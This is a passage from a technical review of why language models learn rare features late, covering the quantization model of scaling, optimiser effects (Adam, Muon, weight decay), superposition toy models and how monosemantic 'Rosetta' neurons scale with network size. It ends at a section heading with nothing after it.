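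Loss curves for individual tokens give only limited support to the idea of discrete quanta. As model size increased, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size. On most tokens it improved at several sizes, which fits this idea only if those predictions depend on several quanta at once. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes. They acknowledge that a single smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops may be noise.

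In the most direct test, Michaud and colleagues looked for the quanta themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats. For each token, they calculated the gradient, which describes how small changes to the weights would change the loss. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that these probably rely on the same part of the network. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numerical sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.083 predicted from an α of 0.083.

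Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, which makes the two figures compatible. But that margin is more than twice the value of α, so the measurement barely constrains α. When they applied the method to their artificial problem, where the true exponent was −1.4, they got about −1.1. The test also provides almost no evidence about rare skills. A sample of 10,000 tokens would almost always miss a one-in-a-million skill, and the test includes a skill's tokens only if the smallest model has already learned it.

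The model also simplifies by treating quanta as independent. If skills build on one another, a common skill might have to wait for a rarer one. Assuming that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount is a simplification too, but it matters less. Michaud and colleagues also worked out a case in which the loss before learning is −ln *p_k* and falls to zero, so rarer quanta lower the loss more per use. The excess loss then contains an extra term proportional to *n*^(−α) ln *n*. With α = 0.1 and a million quanta already learned, doubling the data lowers the excess by about 4% instead of 6%, so the curve looks even flatter.

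### Other explanations for the slow decline

Several later theories explain similar loss curves differently. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) accepts the idea of quanta but finds that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly networks improve with training steps. It proposes a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another and the loss falls with the same exponent for training steps as for model size. The number of skills would then grow in proportion to the number of steps. With α = 0.1, doubling the steps would double the number of skills and lower the excess loss by 7%, a slightly larger gap between the growth in skills and the fall in loss than in the quantization model. The paper doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling either.

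Brill derives the power law in frequencies from more basic assumptions about the data. In this theory, a network's error on each subtask shrinks gradually as the network devotes more capacity to it. If the errors shrink quickly, the loss depends mainly on how many rare subtasks remain unlearned, as in the quantization model. If they shrink slowly, the loss falls further as the network refines subtasks it has already begun to learn, including common ones, so a slow decline in the loss would not be mainly a sign of new rare features.

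Barkeshli and colleagues showed that loss can follow a power law even when the frequencies in the training data do not. They trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a random graph of 8,192 points joined by 53,292 links. At each step, the walk follows a randomly chosen link from its current point. In the long run, it crosses every link equally often in each direction, so all possible moves are equally rare, each making up about one step in 107,000. The loss still fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an average exponent of 0.75, and a power law fitted far better than an exponential curve.

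A network can improve along a power law like this one just by refining what it knows about equally common things. For example, a learner that estimates the probability of each move by counting has an expected excess loss roughly proportional to 1/*D*, where *D* is the amount of data, because its estimates get more accurate as *D* grows. But with an exponent of 0.75, doubling the data removes about 40% of the excess loss, so the random walks don't reproduce the very slow decline that makes language models' curves look flat.

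Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, attribute the decline to context length instead. They start from two measurable properties of text. Let *H_n* be the lowest possible loss when predicting a token from the *n* tokens before it. This falls toward its limit as *n*^(−γ). The strongest statistical link between tokens *n* positions apart weakens as *n*^(−β). A sample of *P* tokens has random noise of about *P*^(−1/2), so a model can detect the link only if *n*^(−β) is larger than that. The longest context it can use is then

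*n** ∝ *P*^(1/(2β))

Substituting *n** into *H_n* gives an excess loss proportional to *P*^(−γ/(2β)). For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the measured values are γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions agree well with the loss of models trained from scratch, although the theory has no parameters fitted to the loss curves. On TinyStories, doubling the data should make the usable context about 48% longer and lower the excess loss by 12%.

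On this account, a model learns late in training to use weak links between distant tokens, and those tokens may be common words. Cagnetta and colleagues also tested whether models were still improving at using short contexts. On TinyStories, the loss with up to 12 tokens of context approached its limit faster than the overall loss did. This is evidence against a large contribution from rare features that need only a few preceding words, such as the usual ending of an uncommon phrase. But TinyStories consists of simple generated stories, which probably contain few rare names and facts, so it's a poor place to look for such features. The usable context in these experiments also reached only a few tens of tokens, far less than in large models.

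Theorists have proved versions of the quantization account in restricted settings. Cagnetta and colleagues list three, including work by Ren and colleagues (2025) in which a two-layer network generates the training labels and its individual neurons act as the quanta. Other theories derive power laws from superposition without assuming that feature frequencies follow a power law.

One could separate the two accounts in a real training run by grouping validation tokens by how rare their relevant features are and how far back the useful context lies. If rarity is the main cause, late improvement should be concentrated on tokens with rare features, even when the useful context is nearby. If context length is the main cause, the tokens that improve most should be those that depend on distant context, including those whose features are common.

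## Why rare features are learned late

The quantization model assumes that a network learns something once it has seen it a certain number of times. Gradient descent, the basic training method, gives a reason to expect roughly this. At each step it moves every weight a small distance against the gradient of the aggregate loss, and this gradient is an average with the same weighting as the loss itself:

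∇*L* = Σ_k *q_k* ∇*L_k*

If a weight matters only for tokens of kind *k*, its average gradient is *q_k* times what it would be if every token were of that kind. The factor that makes a rare feature hard to detect in the loss therefore also makes it slow to form.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a toy problem in which each class has its own weight *w_k* and its own loss, ½*w_k*². With a learning rate η, the weight after *t* steps is

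*w_k*(*t*) = (1 − η*q_k*)^*t* *w_k*(0)

Raising the learning rate doesn't solve the problem, because training on the most common class becomes unstable at rates much above 1/*q*₁, where *q*₁ is that class's frequency. At a learning rate of 1/*q*₁, the most common class is learned in one step, while a class 1,000 times rarer still has 37% of its starting weight after 1,000 steps.

### A network with an exact solution

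In the toy problem, every class improves from the first step, but at different speeds. Adding a second layer of weights creates a long delay before any visible improvement. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the learning dynamics of a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. They split the task into modes, each pairing one input pattern with one output pattern. If one weight carries a mode into the hidden layer and another carries it out, the mode's size *a* is the product of the two weights. Its squared error is proportional to (*s* − *a*)², where *s* is the mode's target size.

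The gradient for each weight is multiplied by the other weight, so two small weights give each other only a small push. If they start out equal, the size follows

τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Integrating from a starting size *a*₀ gives the time at which the mode reaches half its final size:

*t*½ = (τ/2*s*) ln((*s* − *a*₀)/*a*₀)

With *a*₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 1 is half formed after about 3.5τ, and a mode of strength 0.01 after about 110τ. When the strong mode is half formed, the weak one has only grown from 0.001 to 0.00106. The weak mode's initial squared error is about one ten-thousandth of the strong mode's, so the total loss barely changes when the weak mode forms.

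The strength *s* is a singular value of the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs, summed over the training examples. It depends on how strongly the output follows the input and on how many examples share the relationship. Saxe and colleagues assume whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and rescaled to the same overall size. Suppose an input is present in a fraction *q* of examples and should produce an output of size *m*. Whitening multiplies the input by 1/√*q*, so the strength is *q* × *m*/√*q*, or *m*√*q*. The example's hundredfold gap in strength therefore corresponds to a 10,000-fold gap in frequency.

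Whitening favours rare inputs, and nothing guarantees that a language model's hidden layers do anything similar. Without it, the same derivation gives

*t*½ = (τ/2*qm*) ln((*m* − *a*₀)/*a*₀)

Now a feature that is 10,000 times rarer takes 10,000 times as long to learn, instead of 32 times. Since *q* × *t*½ doesn't depend on *q*, the network needs the same number of examples to learn any feature of a given size, as the quantization model assumes.

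The exact solution requires starting weights that keep the modes from interfering with each other. Saxe and colleagues also simulated linear networks with small random starting weights, and a nonlinear network, on a task with 32 input patterns. Both kinds of network followed the predicted curves reasonably well, though the researchers warn that the match for the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

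### Word frequencies and the optimiser

Slow learning of rare words matters in language because together they make up much of the text. In a 32,000-word vocabulary that follows Zipf's law exactly, the 180 most common words make up about half of all text, so an optimiser that fails to learn the other 31,820 leaves about half the text poorly predicted.

Kunstner and colleagues saw this when they trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia articles. They divided the tokens by frequency into groups that each held about 10% of the data. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from random batches, the loss on the rarest groups hardly fell. With Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, the loss fell in every group.

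Experiments on image data tested whether frequency was the cause. On a subset of ImageNet with equally common classes, a ResNet-18 trained about as well with SGD as with Adam. When the classes were resampled to follow Zipf's law, SGD fell behind on the rare ones. Another experiment added about 10,000 classes of five images each to a set of handwritten digits, by copying digits and marking them with a barcode. These classes were about 1,000 times rarer than the originals but made up half the data, and gradient descent made almost no progress on them. Using the whole dataset at every step didn't help, so the cause isn't that small batches miss rare classes. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD.

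Adam does better because it rescales each weight's update. It keeps running averages of the weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If a gradient has the steady value *qg*, the update is proportional to *qg*/√(*q*²*g*²), which is 1 or −1 whatever the frequency *q*. Sign descent, which uses only the sign of the gradient, performed much like Adam in these experiments. For a simplified problem, Kunstner and colleagues prove that the loss on class *k* falls as 1/(*q_k* *t*) under gradient descent with very small steps, but exponentially and at the same rate for all classes under sign descent.

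The frequency cancels completely only if the gradient is steady, and for a rare feature it isn't. Suppose a feature appears in a fraction π of batches, with gradient *g* in those batches and zero in the others. The average gradient is π*g* and the root of the average square is √π *g*. Adam divides the first by the second, so the typical update is proportional to √π. If the gaps between appearances are much longer than the period Adam averages over, each appearance moves the weight by a fixed total, so progress is again proportional to frequency. That total is about 5.8 times the learning rate with the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, which control how fast the two averages decay. Which case applies depends on the batch size. A one-in-a-million feature appears about four times in a batch of 4 million tokens, but in only one of every 244 batches of 4,096 tokens.

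Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, calculated how much the choice of optimiser matters when token frequencies follow Zipf's law. Their model predicts each token from the one before it, with a squared-error loss and a vocabulary of *d* tokens. Gradient descent needs about ½*d*^(1−ε) steps to reduce the excess loss to a fraction ε of its starting value. For a vocabulary of 32,000, it needs about 90 steps to remove half the excess and about 5,700 to remove 90%. Each doubling of the number of steps removes another 6.7% of the original excess, because the model learns the next group of rarer tokens.

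Sign descent needs a number of steps proportional to √*d*. The formula gives about 210 steps for the 90% reduction, provided the step size suits the length of the run. On real text from OpenWebText with 32,000 tokens, both optimisers came close to the predictions. But sign descent's advantage depends on the long tail. If frequencies fell faster than under Zipf's law, the number of steps gradient descent needs wouldn't grow with the vocabulary, and sign descent would scale worse.

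Muon, a newer optimiser, works on whole matrices of weights. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that some weight matrices store facts as a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a subject with an answer. The gradient is a similar sum, in which common facts have larger terms. Muon decomposes the gradient matrix into perpendicular directions and gives them all the same size, so common facts no longer dominate the update.

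One experiment trained a model with 160 million parameters on made-up biographies of more than 200,000 people, whose frequencies in the training data followed a power law. The model had to answer questions about details such as a person's birthday or employer. It soon answered almost perfectly about the most frequent people, whether it was trained with SGD, Adam or Muon. On the rarest people, Adam did better than SGD, and Muon did much better than Adam.

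Their theory covers a single layer that stores *K* facts. Suppose common facts are 16 times as frequent as rare ones, as in one of their tests, and gradient descent takes one step large enough to make the best-learned fact nearly certain. The worst-learned fact then has a probability of at most about *K*^(−15/16), which is hardly better than guessing among *K* answers. Muon learns all the facts almost equally well. Adam, which they simplify to sign descent, can learn the facts evenly or unevenly, depending on how the network represents them.

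On ordinary web text, Muon reached a validation loss of 3.57 nats after 10,000 steps, compared with 3.92 for Adam. Using Muon only for the parts of the network thought to store facts kept most of the gain. The loss wasn't split by token frequency, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rare tokens.

Adam can also leave rare tokens worse off than plain gradient descent would, at least in the output layer. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, points out that the gradient lowers a rare token's score slightly at every step where the token is absent, and raises it a lot when the token appears. Adam's divisor is largest just after an appearance and shrinks during the gap that follows. It therefore weakens the upward push and strengthens the later downward ones. For RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging of the gradient itself, Kar derives where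 the token's predicted probability *p* settles if it appears at regular intervals:

*p*/*q* ≈ κ / (2(*e*^(κ/2) − 1)), with κ = (1 − β₂)/(*qB*)

Here *B* is the number of tokens in a batch, and κ compares the gap between appearances with the optimiser's memory. With batches of 4,096 tokens and β₂ = 0.95, the predicted probability of a one-in-a-million token settles at about 1.4% of its true frequency. With batches of 4 million tokens, it settles at 99.7%, so the bias matters mainly for small batches or extremely rare tokens. A lower learning rate only slows the approach to the same biased value.

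The formula is less accurate when tokens arrive at random. In a test with 5,000 tokens, it predicted that tokens with κ near 5 would get 22% of their true frequency, but RMSProp gave them about 3%. SGD was off by only about 4% on average for tokens with κ of at least 1. These experiments are small and concern the scores of output tokens, so they don't show that hidden features are affected in the same way.

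### Weight decay and a falling learning rate

So far a rare feature is only slow, and enough training would eventually produce it. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, can stop it from ever becoming strong. Take a weight that serves a single feature under plain gradient descent. The loss pulls it with an average force *qg*, where *g* is the pull on tokens that contain the feature, and the decay pulls it back with a force λ*w*:

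d*w*/d*t* = η(*qg* − λ*w*)

The two forces balance at *w* = *qg*/λ. With *g* = 1 and λ = 0.0001, a feature present in 1% of tokens has a limit of 100, so long before decay matters, it will normally reach its useful strength and *g* will fall to near zero. A feature present in one in a million tokens stops growing at 0.01.

Two layers turn this limit into a cutoff. Adding decay to the two-layer network with unwhitened inputs gives

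τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*q*(*m* − *a*) − λ)

If *qm* is below λ, the right-hand side is negative for every positive *a*, so the feature shrinks toward zero no matter how long training lasts. If *qm* is just above λ, the feature grows extremely slowly and settles at *m* − λ/*q*, which is close to zero.

Most language models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies the decay separately, after rescaling the gradient. For a feature that appears in nearly every batch, the rescaled pull has a size of about 1 whatever the frequency. The limit is then about 1/λ, or 10 with the common setting λ = 0.1, so decay no longer singles out the rarer features. (If the decay were part of the gradient, Adam would rescale both together and the balance would stay at *qg*/λ.)

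Frequency matters again for a feature that is absent from most batches. Its average pull is about 5.8π, where π is the fraction of batches that contain it, so its limit is 5.8π/λ, or 0.058 for a feature in one batch out of 1,000. This limit caps the feature's strength but doesn't prevent it from being learned, because the rescaled pull doesn't weaken when the weights are small. Larger batches let rarer features grow strong because more of the batches contain them.

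*The Fair Language Model Paradox* (Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero, 2024) measured how weight decay affects rare tokens in models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters, trained with AdamW on film reviews. Raising the decay coefficient λ from 0 to 1 increased the average training loss from 0.051 to 0.068 nats. A balanced loss, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, rose from 0.066 to 0.163. The harm therefore fell mainly on rare tokens, where it has little effect on the average loss. The models learned frequent tokens faster in all the runs, and the gap widened with more decay.

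At λ = 0.1 the balanced loss was only 0.070, so the effect is small at ordinary settings. The runs were also too short to test the limits derived above, because at Pinto and colleagues' learning rates, decay at λ = 1 removes only about 22% of an unused weight over all 10,000 steps. Most weights would still have been far from their balance point.

A falling learning rate also slows the growth of late features. In the gradient descent formulas, progress depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, not on the number of steps. If the rate follows a cosine curve down to zero, the second half of training contributes 18% of that sum, the last quarter 2.5% and the last tenth 0.16%. A feature that has barely started by then will probably not form, even if it would have formed at a constant rate.

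Smaller steps also help features that already exist. In the bigram model of Kunstner and Bach, sign descent moves each weight by a fixed step η, so the weight overshoots its target and then oscillates about η/2 away from it. This oscillation obscures links between words whose correct weight is smaller than η, which include most unusual continuations, until the step size is reduced. Lowering the learning rate late in training can therefore make weak associations more accurate while keeping new ones from starting to form.

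### Frequency or difficulty

The biographies give the clearest evidence that rarity alone delays learning. Every fact has the same form, so questions about people who appear rarely in the training data are no harder than questions about people who appear often. Accuracy is still higher for the people who appear more often.

Difficulty alone can also delay learning. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to work out chains of addition, subtraction and multiplication and give the remainder after division by 23. Chains of each length from 1 to 10 made up a tenth of the data, but the network still learned them strictly in order of length. How often each kind of example occurred therefore can't explain the order. The component skills weren't equally common, though, because a long chain needs every operation that a short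 chain needs, and more.

Frequent examples also speed up learning only if they share a pattern the network can reuse. Kunstner and colleagues note that gradient descent learns common and rare classes equally fast if all the examples are nearly perpendicular to each other as vectors. In that case, examples of a common class share nothing, so learning one doesn't help with the next. A word's frequency can likewise be a poor guide to the frequency of the feature that predicts it. For example, "the" is a common word, but a feature that predicts it as the last word of a rare book title is rare.

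In real text, rarity and difficulty are hard to separate. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and recorded the loss on individual tokens at many checkpoints. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took the curve's midpoint as the learning time. The model learned rarer tokens later on average, across the whole range of frequencies. But learning time also rose steadily with the amount of context needed to predict a token well, which fits the explanation by Cagnetta and colleagues. The model learned tokens from books and general web pages early and tokens from code last.

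They didn't compare tokens of equal frequency that need different amounts of context, or tokens of different frequency that need the same amount. Frequency and the amount of context needed are probably related, because any particular long stretch of text is rarer than the short phrases inside it. They have published the loss curves of a million tokens, so others could make these comparisons.

The timing of a token's drop was similar in runs with different random seeds, which suggests that it depends mostly on the data. In the two-layer linear network, a mode that forms 100 times later also takes about 100 times as long to rise, but in the measured curves, late drops had much the same shape as early ones. Adam may partly explain this difference, since its steps don't shrink in proportion to a feature's frequency. However, a feature that was delayed by something else and then formed quickly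 would produce a drop with the same shape.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also changed the frequencies directly in a smaller model. They gave more weight to texts with many tokens due to be learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and less to texts with few. The validation loss on the original mix then fell 11% faster. This is good evidence that frequency affects when a model learns something, although they chose the texts by learning time, not rarity.

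Some features form late even though they are useful very often. Pythia's induction features, for example, formed after the features that track the previous token and may have depended on them.

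## When a rare feature gets a neuron of its own

Some learned features, like the one for Arabic script, are spread across many neurons instead of having one to themselves. A feature's frequency and usefulness affect both when the network learns it and whether it gets its own neuron. Because neurons are limited, rare features mostly don't get their own, but wider networks have room for rarer ones.

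### Ignoring, sharing or dedicating

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this choice in very small networks. The input **x** is a list of *n* made-up features, each of which is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

**h** = *W***x**, **x′** = ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**)

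Each feature *i* has a direction, given by one column of *W*, and an importance *I_i*, which multiplies the squared error on that feature in the loss. After training, the network either does not represent the feature, stores it in superposition with others, or gives it a dimension of its own.

Two features and one dimension are enough to show what decides between them. The network can keep one feature and ignore the other, or it can store both by pointing them in opposite directions. In that case the ReLU recovers either feature perfectly when it appears alone, and errors arise only when both are present. If **b** is zero and the features occur independently with frequencies *q_i* and *q_j*, the average losses are

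ignoring feature *i*: *q_i* *I_i* / 3

sharing between *i* and *j*: *q_i* *q_j* (*I_i* + *I_j*) / 6

Elhage and colleagues compared these options for equally common features, but the same arithmetic applies when frequencies differ. If three equally important features have frequencies of 10%, 1% and 0.1% and must fit in two dimensions, dropping the rarest adds 0.00033 to the loss. Pairing the two rarer features adds only 0.0000033, because they almost never appear together, and it leaves the common feature with a dimension to itself. Giving the rarest feature its own dimension would mean pairing the other two, which adds as much loss as dropping the rarest. A rare feature can therefore share a dimension with little loss, and giving it a dedicated one is a poor use of space.

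A feature can still become too rare for the network to keep. In another experiment, five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, shared two dimensions, and their directions formed a regular pentagon. When the researchers made one feature rarer, its neighbours moved closer to it. When they made it rarer still, the network abruptly dropped it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap, so a common feature slightly activates the output for a rare one. These false signals occur as often as the common feature does, while the benefit of storing the rare feature shrinks as it becomes rarer, so below some frequency the errors outweigh the benefit.

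Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained similar toy models with 1,000 features of unequal frequency. More common features tended to be better represented. Most features were either stored, with a direction of length close to 1, or not stored, with a length close to 0. Changing the weight decay changed the degree of superposition, so the training settings, as well as the data, influence how many features share space.

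### From dimensions to neurons

Rotating the compressed layer in these toy models needn't change the output, so its axes have no special meaning and its dimensions aren't yet neurons. When Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to that layer, features lined up with individual neurons, and many neurons represented only one feature. With 10 features and five neurons, the best solutions shifted from monosemantic to polysemantic neurons as the features became rarer, and some networks contained both. The shift was clearest in the best of 1,000 networks trained for each setting, so an ordinary training run may show it less clearly.

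That network gains nothing from its hidden ReLU, so the researchers also trained networks on a task that needs one, computing the absolute value of each feature. The simplest method takes two neurons per feature, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), so 40 neurons could handle only 20 of the 100 features this way. Each neuron represented a single feature when features were common, but the networks used superposition to handle more features when they were sufficiently rare. At intermediate levels of rarity, the neurons for the most important features tended to remain monosemantic while others represented several features.

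Many neurons in these networks had one feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Their strongest activity came almost entirely from the main feature, and their weaker activity was a mixture. Network Dissection and most tests on language models use only strong activity, so such a neuron could count as interpretable even though it also carries other features. A neuron could also start passing these tests late in training because the weight on its main feature had grown, without the network having learned anything new.

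Elhage and colleagues expect superposition and the mix of neuron types to carry over to real networks, but they are much less sure that the geometry will. The toy tasks also set each feature's importance separately from its frequency, whereas in a language model most rare features have little effect on the average loss.

### An allocation model for neurons

Dravid and colleagues derive a formula from this competition for how many features get their own neuron. They rank features by importance, meaning how much a feature helps to reduce the loss, which reflects its frequency and how well it predicts the output. The feature ranked *r* has an importance *w_r* proportional to *r*^(−β), with β greater than 1.

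The isolation score *s_r* measures how cleanly feature *r* is represented by the neuron that represents it best. It is the variance in that neuron's activity that comes from the feature, divided by the variance from everything else, including noise. A score of 0 means that no neuron singles out the feature at all. A feature with a score above 1 accounts for more than half of the variance in its neuron. Two features can't both do that on the same neuron, so counting the features with scores above 1 also counts distinct neurons.

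The network's problem is then to maximise

Σ_r *w_r* ln(1 + *s_r*), subject to Σ_r *s_r* ≤ κ*N*

where *N* is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm comes from treating a neuron as a noisy measurement of its feature. If both the feature and the noise follow a bell curve, the measurement reduces uncertainty about the feature by ½ ln(1 + *s_r*) nats, so making a clean neuron even cleaner brings less and less benefit. The limit on the total follows from assuming that activity has a bounded average variance per neuron, and that noise never falls below some minimum.

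At the best allocation, an extra unit of isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any. This means that *w_r*/(1 + *s_r*) is equal for all of them. If *r*₀ is the rank at which isolation runs out, then

*s_r* = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1 for *r* < *r*₀, and *s_r* = 0 for *r* ≥ *r*₀

Adding up these scores and setting the total equal to the budget gives

κ*N* = (*r*₀^β − β*r*₀)/(β − 1) + 1

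For a large network the term *r*₀^β dominates, so *r*₀ grows in proportion to *N*^(1/β). The features that score above a threshold τ are those ranked above *r*₀(1 + τ)^(−1/β), so their number also grows as *N*^(1/β), which is slower than *N* because β is greater than 1.

If β is 1.5, a network with ten times as many neurons isolates about 4.6 times as many features (10^(1/1.5)), so the share of neurons with an isolated feature falls to 46% of what it was. With κ and τ both set to 1 for illustration, a network of one million neurons isolates about 4,000 features, or 0.4% of its neurons. A network of ten million isolates about 18,500, or 0.19%.

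The formula also implies that the least important feature with its own neuron has an importance proportional to *r*₀^(−β), and therefore to 1/*N*. If every feature reduces the loss by the same amount each time it occurs, a network with ten times as many neurons can isolate features that are ten times rarer. Features below this importance remain in superposition, however well the network has learned them.

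The model describes the best possible allocation, which gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find. Dravid and colleagues ran a simulation that closely matched the predicted exponents, but they built the predicted isolation scores into the artificial activity. The simulation therefore shows that their method for finding isolated neurons works under the model's assumptions, but not that training produces those scores.

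### Neurons that recur across models

No one can measure isolation scores directly in a real network, because nobody has the full list of its features. Dravid and colleagues instead counted what they call Rosetta neurons, which behave similarly in separately trained models. They ran two models on the same set of about 10 million tokens and counted a pair of neurons as a match if each had its highest correlation with the other. Under the allocation model, two neurons that both isolate the same feature with score *s* have a correlation of *s*/(1 + *s*). Neurons that respond to mixtures of features are harder to match, because each model mixes its features differently.

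The language models came from four families and had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters and about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, going from the smallest model to the largest increases the number of Rosetta neurons about tenfold and reduces their share of all neurons to about a fifth of what it was. Vision models with up to 5 billion parameters had the same range of exponents.

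Two controls suggest that the matches are real. Untrained networks produced few matches, and the number did not grow steadily with network size. When the researchers scrambled the order of one model's activity, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. The power laws fit with *R*² values around 0.99, but the curves for pairs of model families have only three to six points each, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it would be with more points. DINOv3, a family of vision models, showed no clear trend. Dravid and colleagues suggest that its training method is responsible, because it pushes intermediate layers to keep statistics from earlier in training.

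If the allocation model is right, the measured exponents imply that β is between about 1.4 and 2. In the quantization model, the exponent for frequencies is 1 + α. Michaud and colleagues obtained an α of 0.083 from Pythia, so if importance were just frequency, β would be about 1.08 and the number of Rosetta neurons would grow with an exponent of 0.92, well above the measured range. Importance may fall faster than frequency, or one of the models may be wrong about real networks. The results of Barkeshli and colleagues imply an α of about 1, which would give a growth exponent of 0.5, at the bottom of the range.

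The allocation model also predicts that isolated neurons become cleaner as networks grow. To test this in language models, the researchers compared each neuron's output direction with the direction for every token in the vocabulary, then measured how strongly the neuron favoured a few tokens over the rest. This selectivity increased with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed close to zero for the others.

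For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that most activated each neuron and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. The share of neurons judged monosemantic rose with model size among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others. As a check, GPT-5.4 also predicted which of 10 new pictures would activate a neuron, and it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judgments are less reliable for weaker activity, since the top 20 pictures can leave out secondary features like those Elhage and colleagues found in toy networks.

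In larger Pythia models, the strongest activity of Rosetta neurons came increasingly from code and mathematics, relative to how common those kinds of text are. Randomly chosen other neurons showed no such shift. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture of data, so the larger ones hadn't trained on a larger share of code. The shift fits the prediction that wider networks have neurons for less common features, but code makes up 12% of the tokens and mathematics 3%, so neither is rare as a whole. The study doesn't report how often individual neurons fire, which would test the prediction more directly.

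One case study shows how specific such a neuron can be. The researchers chose one neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters because it responded most strongly to JavaScript. They used it to pick out the JavaScript functions from a separate collection of functions in six programming languages, where JavaScript made up about 6% of the tokens. The selection was almost perfect, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98. A JavaScript-related neuron from outside the Rosetta group scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 from random selection.

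### What the model implies about training

All of these results compare trained networks of different sizes. Dravid and colleagues leave the emergence of such neurons during training to future work, so applying the allocation model to training time is conjecture. One can't simply replace *N* with the number of training steps, because the number of neurons, and therefore the capacity to isolate features, stays fixed during training.

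A more careful extension assumes that a network learns features in order of importance and always divides its budget optimally among those it has learned so far. Early on, every new feature gets its own neuron. Once the network has learned about as many features as its budget can isolate, newer and less important ones go into superposition. In the illustration with a million neurons, the number of isolated neurons would level off at roughly 4,000, while the network could go on learning millions of rarer features as directions.

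This would count against the claim that interpretable neurons keep forming because the network is learning ever rarer features. Rare features would still form late, but researchers would need an autoencoder to find them. The slowing growth that Nandan and colleagues measured in GPT-2 Small is compatible with such a limit, but three measurements from one model can't show that the limit exists.

Real training could differ from this picture because a network may first represent a feature in a neuron shared with other features and give it its own neuron much later, if separating them reduces the loss only slightly. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the share of a dimension that a feature occupied sometimes jumped suddenly during training, and some features swapped places. The loss fell very little at one such jump and more at another. If larger networks behave like this, some late interpretable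 neurons could hold features that the network had already learned. Elhage and colleagues didn't determine whether superposition appears early or only once a network runs short of space, and they consider their findings about training among the least likely to generalise.

### Whether monosemantic neurons decline with scale

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, appear to contradict the Rosetta results. They argue that monosemantic neurons become scarcer as models grow, that this helps larger models perform better, and that suppressing such neurons during training could therefore improve a model. They compared Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters using the score

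φ(*z*) = (*z* − *z̄*)²/*S*²

where *z* is a neuron's output on one input, *z̄* is its average and *S*² its variance. For each of 1,000 random neurons per model, they found the labelled feature, such as a language or a programming language, with the highest average score. They then compared the scores on that feature with the scores on all inputs. The two sets became more alike as models grew, which means that a typical neuron in a larger model distinguishes less sharply between the labels.

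A random sample of neurons measures the share that are monosemantic, not their total number. Suppose a model with 40,000 neurons has 2,000 monosemantic ones, and that this number grows as the 0.6 power of the total neuron count. A model with 2 million neurons would then have about 21,000. A random sample of 1,000 neurons would include about 50 monosemantic ones from the small model but only about 10 from the large one. The share would fall even though the number had grown about tenfold. The results of Wang, Di and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Dravid and colleagues if "decline" refers to the share.

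The comparison between the two sets of scores is also biased against rare features. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A neuron that fires on every English text and nothing else produces a large gap, but one that fires only on English texts about a topic making up 0.1% of the English sample produces a gap of at most 0.001. If larger models add neurons for rarer things, this test would barely detect them. The average scores also fell with size and don't have this weakness, so the decline in the typical neuron is probably real.

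Larger models perform better and have a lower share of monosemantic neurons, but this correlation doesn't show that suppressing such neurons in a model of fixed size would help. In the allocation model, the share falls because a wider network stores many more unimportant features in mixtures. The isolated neurons are still the best use of the budget, and mixing other features into them would make the result worse. The researchers describe their suppression method as effective for Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Even if suppression improved performance, it could be working as a general form of regularisation, so the improvement wouldn't establish that monosemantic neurons had been limiting the model's performance.

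Wang, Di and colleagues also cite earlier work in which monosemantic neurons mattered less to the performance of larger models. Rarity is another possible explanation, because removing a neuron changes the average loss less if the neuron represents a rarer feature.

### Rare features and memorised examples

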